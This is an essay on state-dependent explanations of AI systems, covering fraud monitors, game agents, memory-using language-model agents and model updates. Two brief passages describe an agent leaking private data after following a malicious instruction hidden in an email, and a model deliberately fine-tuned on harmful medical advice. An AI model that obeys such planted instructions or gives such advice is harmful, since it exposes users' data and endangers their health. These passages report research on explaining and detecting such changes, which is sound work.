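An explanation can be accurate when someone gives it and wrong a week later because the system has changed. A state-dependent explanation is correct only for a particular state or version of a system. The state consists of the system's current activations and whatever it carries over from earlier inputs. (Wolf, Galanti and Hazan's "internal state" covered only the activations.) Researchers have no settled term for such explanations. They write about run transparency, update opacity or coherence over time, and each phrase covers part of the problem.

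### Four sources of dependence

The bank's loan model stores nothing between applicants, but its activations still differ with each application, so an explanation that refers to them may hold for only one input. The six units that carry the effect of three missed payments on one applicant's score may have almost no effect on the score of a self-employed applicant with heavy debts.

Other systems carry information over from earlier inputs. A chatbot's reply to "What about the other one?" depends on the conversation so far. Strictly speaking, the language model itself has no memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that any information from after training has to reach a model through its input, and that even the earliest chatbots could hold a conversation only because their software fed them the conversation history. One can count this history as state or as part of a very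 long input. The output is the same either way, but someone who asks why the chatbot gave a certain reply probably thinks of the input as only her last message.

The weights can also change, as when the bank retrains its network. The need for an explanation also depends on what the recipient already knows. In an example from *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a household robot heads for the kitchen. A user who ordered it to clean there needs no explanation, but a user who doesn't know about the order needs one. Humphreys' definition of opacity allowed for this too, since it concerns what one person knows at one time.

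Activations, carried-over memory and weights fit into a single description of the system:

yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ; Wᵥ),

sₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ, sₜ; Wᵥ).

Here xₜ is the input at step t, sₜ is the state the system has carried over, Wᵥ are the weights of version v, and yₜ is the output. The activations are the values f produces while computing yₜ. The function g updates the state for the next step.

These equations do not include the recipient of the explanation. Her knowledge affects which explanation is worth giving her, but it can't make a true explanation false. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) draws a similar distinction by modeling which answers a person in a given role can get from a system, but not whether she can understand them.

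### A monitor with a memory

Suppose the bank also runs a simple fraud monitor. For each payment, the monitor receives a number x that measures how unusual the payment is. It also stores a number s, which starts at 0. It flags the payment if x + s is greater than 1, then changes s to 0.5s + x. A customer makes two payments that each score 0.8, followed by one that scores 0.

| Payment | x | s | x + s | Flag | Next s |
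|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | No | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Yes | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Yes | 0.6 |

"The monitor flagged the second payment because it scored 0.8" is an incomplete explanation, since the first payment also scored 0.8 and raised no flag. The explanation has to mention both scores, because the monitor would not have flagged the second payment if either had been 0.2 or less. The monitor also flagged the third payment even though it was ordinary, and nothing about that payment explains the flag.

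Substituting the earlier values of s shows how far back the monitor's memory goes. It raises a flag when

xₜ + xₜ₋₁ + 0.5xₜ₋₂ + 0.25xₜ₋₃ + … > 1.

The previous payment counts as much as the current one, and the influence of older ones halves at each step. If the customer's next three payments after the first two all score 0, s falls to 0.15, and another payment of 0.8 raises no flag. The statement "A payment of 0.8 raises a flag" was true of the monitor after the first payment but is false after these three.

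The formula is true at every step, so describing how the monitor works doesn't require a state-dependent explanation. But to explain one particular flag, someone has to put the customer's numbers into the formula, so somebody must have recorded them.

### What happened on one occasion

The philosopher Kathleen Creel calls this sort of knowledge run transparency. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), she defines it as knowledge of what happened on one occasion when a program ran, including the machine it ran on and the data it received. She distinguishes it from functional transparency, which is knowledge of the algorithm the program follows, and structural transparency, which is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. She argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. For example, an engineer who has read every line of the monitor's code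 still can't explain last Tuesday's flag if nobody kept a record of the payments.

In Creel's clearest example, balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. Nobody could find such an error by studying the algorithm or the code, because both are correct. She also uses the example of scores that predict reoffending from a person's prior arrests, in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race. This example fits less well, since skewed arrest records affect every run in much the same way.

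Run transparency is possible after the program has finished. Creel points out that even a simple calculation is too fast for a person to follow as it happens, but that the person can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. This works only if the logs contain the program's state. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes a method for robots that follow a branching plan of checks and actions. It records every change in the robot's state variables and the result of each step in the plan, then searches that record for changes that would have led to a different decision.

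A complete record isn't always practical. Raw video from a robot's cameras would take up too much storage, so the method in *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (2024) builds a layered summary of the robot's past. When a user asks a question, a language model searches the summary for the answer. The longest tests covered more than six hours of video, or nearly two months of simulated time. The method builds the summary before anyone knows what users will ask, so it may leave out a detail that a later question depends on.

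### Agents that act step by step

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses a series of actions, and the right action at each step depends on the situation, so explanations of these agents usually begin with the current state. In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) built an explanation system of this kind for a bot that plays a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* The bot's state includes the terrain around Mario, the position of the nearest enemy, and whether Mario can jump.

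A user who sees Mario run into an enemy can pause the game, go back along a timeline to an earlier frame, and ask why the bot didn't jump to the right. The answer has four parts:

- **Current state:** the two features that appear most often when the bot chooses the same action in states of similar value, meaning states from which it expects about the same reward.
- **Expected transitions:** how likely the action is to end badly, in words such as "probable" or "almost certain".
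- **Short-term goal:** the kind of reward the bot would collect most of in the next two seconds, according to a simulation.
- **Contrast:** how the results would differ if the bot took the action the user suggested. If she only asks why the bot did what it did, the comparison is with its second-best action.

The simulations are more convincing than the list of features because they start from the frame the user asked about. A listed feature can appear often in similar states without having affected the choice.

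In a test with 13 people who were not experts in reinforcement learning, users diagnosed and repaired the bot's faults. A user repairs the bot by editing its explanation, choosing a better action, a goal and the features that matter, and the bot then trains briefly on that correction. This training changes the bot, so the explanation that led to the repair may no longer be true of it.

*Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) makes the dependence on state explicit in a similar game by using the current frame to select the causal model that is valid at that moment. Its explanations can cite the events that led to an action or the action's effects. For example, running towards an enemy makes sense for an agent that hunts enemies because a collision will help to defeat it. If the game is still in progress, an explanation based on future effects is partly a prediction and may be wrong.

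### Language-model agents that remember

Agents built on language models also act in steps, but much of their state is text. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes each step as an observation, sometimes a retrieval from memory, a run of the model, and an action. In *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025), Bi, Hu and Nasir built a web-browsing agent that retrieves past episodes resembling its present situation, which they call "state-dependent memory". This memory raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 40.3 to 44.1 percent, averaged over several models. An agent like this adds to its memory as it works, so it may handle the same request differently a week later even though its weights haven't changed.

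An explanation of such an agent's action therefore has to identify which parts of its history mattered. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, propose a method for this and apply it to a family's financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal. The user ignores its advice, buys an expensive gaming laptop, and later reports that the laptop helped earn $800. When the user asks about a $1,000 office chair, the assistant recommends it, which neither the question nor the instructions can explain.

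The method has two stages:

1. Show the model its history one step at a time. After each step i, measure ψᵢ, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the action it eventually took. The step's score is the gain, ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁.
2. In the steps with the highest scores, delete one sentence at a time and measure how far the probability falls. Then measure how well each sentence supports the action without the rest of the history, and add the two results.

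For the chair, the highest-scoring step was the user's report about the laptop, and the highest-scoring sentence was the one about earning $800. In another case, an agent leaked private information after opening an email, and the method traced the leak to a malicious instruction in the email.

The fraud monitor example shows a possible weakness in the first stage. Replaying the two payments in order attributes the flag entirely to the second payment, because the flag appears only after that one. Deleting each payment in turn would show that the flag needed both. A language model's probabilities can change more gradually than a flag, but the method could still understate the effect of an early event that matters only in combination with a later one.

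Qian and colleagues tested the second stage on eight constructed histories. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was one of these 94 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a simpler method that only deletes sentences. This is stronger evidence that the explanations match what people would expect than that they are correct, because all five people could be wrong about what influenced the model.

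### After an update

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, coined the term "update opacity" for cases where experts can't tell why an update changed a model's output for the same input. In his example, a doctor enters identical findings for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. Identical findings can also get different diagnoses at the same time if two hospitals update their copies of a model on different local data.

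An ordinary explanation of the new diagnosis describes only the current version, so it doesn't solve this problem. Hatherley suggests developing "bi-factual" explanations, which compare two events that both happened. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, a bi-factual one would show the doctor why the two versions disagreed about the same findings.

He considers the objection that this is a double standard, since human experts also change their minds and don't always tell their colleagues. He replies that people can ask an expert why her advice has changed, and that an update to a model can affect far more decisions at once.

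Even a small update can make an old explanation partly false. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a test in which researchers split a set of income records in half and trained a small decision tree on each half. A prediction of low income had almost the same explanation in both trees, a rule about age, education and capital gains. The rule's upper limit on capital gains was 5,119 in one tree and 5,095.5 in the other, so only the first tree's rule would cover someone with gains of 5,100.

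*Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes explaining an update by subtracting the old model's feature attributions from the new model's. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) go further, treating the change in behaviour as the thing to explain and asking that the explanation show how the update caused it. One of their ten requirements is a check that the change came from this particular update and would not have followed from just any further training.

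They trained a small language model further on harmful medical advice and, as a placebo, trained a second copy the same way on correct advice. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the original model recommended urgent care 29 percent of the time. The harmful training lowered that rate significantly, while the placebo made no significant difference.

For one prompt, an attribution method applied only to the harmful model picked out "headache" as the most influential word. Comparing the harmful model with the original showed that "mild" had gained the most influence. Patching activations from the original model into a late layer of the harmful one raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points. The researchers also traced one dangerous answer to training examples that told people with possible heart attacks to relax and wait.

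Of the 20 features that changed most during training, eight became less active, and none of those eight was among the harmful model's 20 most active features. Someone who examined only that model would see what training had added but not what it had suppressed.

This explanation drew on inputs, activations and training data, so explaining a change between versions may require more stages than explaining an output of either one. But Ciaperoni and colleagues deliberately made one narrow change to the model. An ordinary update may change many things at once, which would make it harder to design a suitable placebo. The researchers also report that some of their requirements take more computing power to meet in larger models.

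### Explanations that seem to contradict each other

Suppose the bank tells one applicant that it refused her because she missed three payments, then lends to someone else who also missed three. The two decisions look inconsistent, but the second applicant may have had large savings. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, note that people expect explanations to stay consistent over time. For example, if a man says he chose a meal because he prefers sausages to poultry, people expect him to choose sausages next time.

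They describe the problem by treating an explanation as a rule. If eₓ is the explanation for input X, then eₓ[Y] is the decision it would imply for another input Y. The system seems to contradict eₓ if it decides differently about Y, or if it reaches the implied decision for a different reason. After an update, the decision about X itself can change, or just the reason for it.

Dix and colleagues suggest four ways to deal with this:

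- **Highlight it.** Tell the user that the new decision appears to conflict with an earlier explanation.
- **Explain it.** Show what makes the cases different, for example with a past borrower whose record lies between the two applicants' records.
- **Constrain the model.** Add artificial training examples that agree with the earlier explanation, so that retraining preserves it.
- **Ensure consistency.** Turn the earlier explanation into a rule and apply it to every new case that is close enough to the old one.

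They report no user test of these strategies. Ensuring consistency is the most questionable for loans, because it makes an explanation true by changing the system. If the bank's letter to the first applicant oversimplified the model, the bank would then judge everyone with a similar record by that oversimplification. It would also have to decide how similar a record must be, and what to do when two old explanations both apply but conflict. Explaining the inconsistency avoids these problems, and it is the only one of the four strategies that helps the applicant judge whether the difference is fair.

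### Presenting a state-dependent explanation

The simplest precaution is to name the version of the system and the time of the decision, so that nobody applies the explanation to a later version by mistake. Some evidence suggests that people benefit from knowing about updates. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Pareek and colleagues that merely telling users about an update can help restore their trust after a failure.

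Hatherley suggests "update cards", which would tell users how a model's performance, training data and limitations have changed. He acknowledges that nobody could keep the cards up to date for a system that changes every other day, and that a list of general changes may not explain a particular decision.

The explanation also has to account for the earlier events that mattered, either with a snapshot of the state or with a timeline. "The payment scored 0.8 when the monitor's running value was already 0.8" is a snapshot. It is enough to work out why the monitor raised a flag, because the earlier payments add no further information once the running value is known, just as training data adds none once a model's weights are known. But a customer who wants to know why an ordinary payment raised a flag needs a timeline, since she wouldn't know what the running value means.

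There is little evidence about which format works better. The players who diagnosed the *Super Mario* bot had a timeline, but there were only 13 of them, and they also had other tools. One developer in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of people who build systems with several language-model agents, valued step-by-step traces for finding particular points in a conversation. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something unexpected happens. If so, the system must already have been keeping a record when it happened.

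Solomon and colleagues provide better evidence about how to show people how far an explanation generalizes. They asked 280 people to correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the agent switched to a new version that fitted the corrections better, though it wasn't always better at the game. Most participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. Some saw them on the board where they had just corrected the agent, others on a random board, and others on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

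When the new version was worse, people who had seen the contrasting board correctly identified which version was better across all boards 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for those who had seen the familiar board. When the new version was better, people who had seen the familiar board were more accurate about performance on that board, at 89.8 percent correct compared with 77.7 percent for the other group. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so their satisfaction would have been a poor guide to which demonstration helped more. By analogy, a refused loan applicant may learn most from seeing how the old and new models treat her own application, while a manager deciding whether to adopt the new model should see the cases on which the two differ most.

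Trust is also a poor guide to whether an explanation of a change is accurate. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) gave people an AI system's advice on whether mushrooms were poisonous or borrowers would default. They then simulated an update that changed the system's explanations, but gave every group the same recommendations. Participants noticed the changes, but there was no reliable evidence that they followed the advice more or less often. In the loan task, where participants had some prior knowledge, their trust and satisfaction depended on whether the new explanations fitted their existing beliefs. A bank could therefore lose trust by accurately reporting a surprising pattern and gain it by giving a false explanation that matches what people already believe.

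All this information takes time to produce and read. The *Super Mario* system took about 5 seconds to explain why the bot hadn't taken an action and about 15 to explain why it had. Hatherley worries that bi-factual explanations and update cards could overload users, though he didn't measure this. Winikoff's study of BDI agents gives the worry some support, since its full explanations didn't earn significantly more trust than no explanation. To save effort, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* suggests explaining only the actions that the particular user is likely to find surprising.

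A short notice can cover most of these points, with the full timeline available on request. For the fraud monitor, it might read: "On 3 March, version 2 of our monitor flagged your second payment because two unusual payments arrived in a row. Neither would have raised a flag on its own. The same payment on another day might not raise one."
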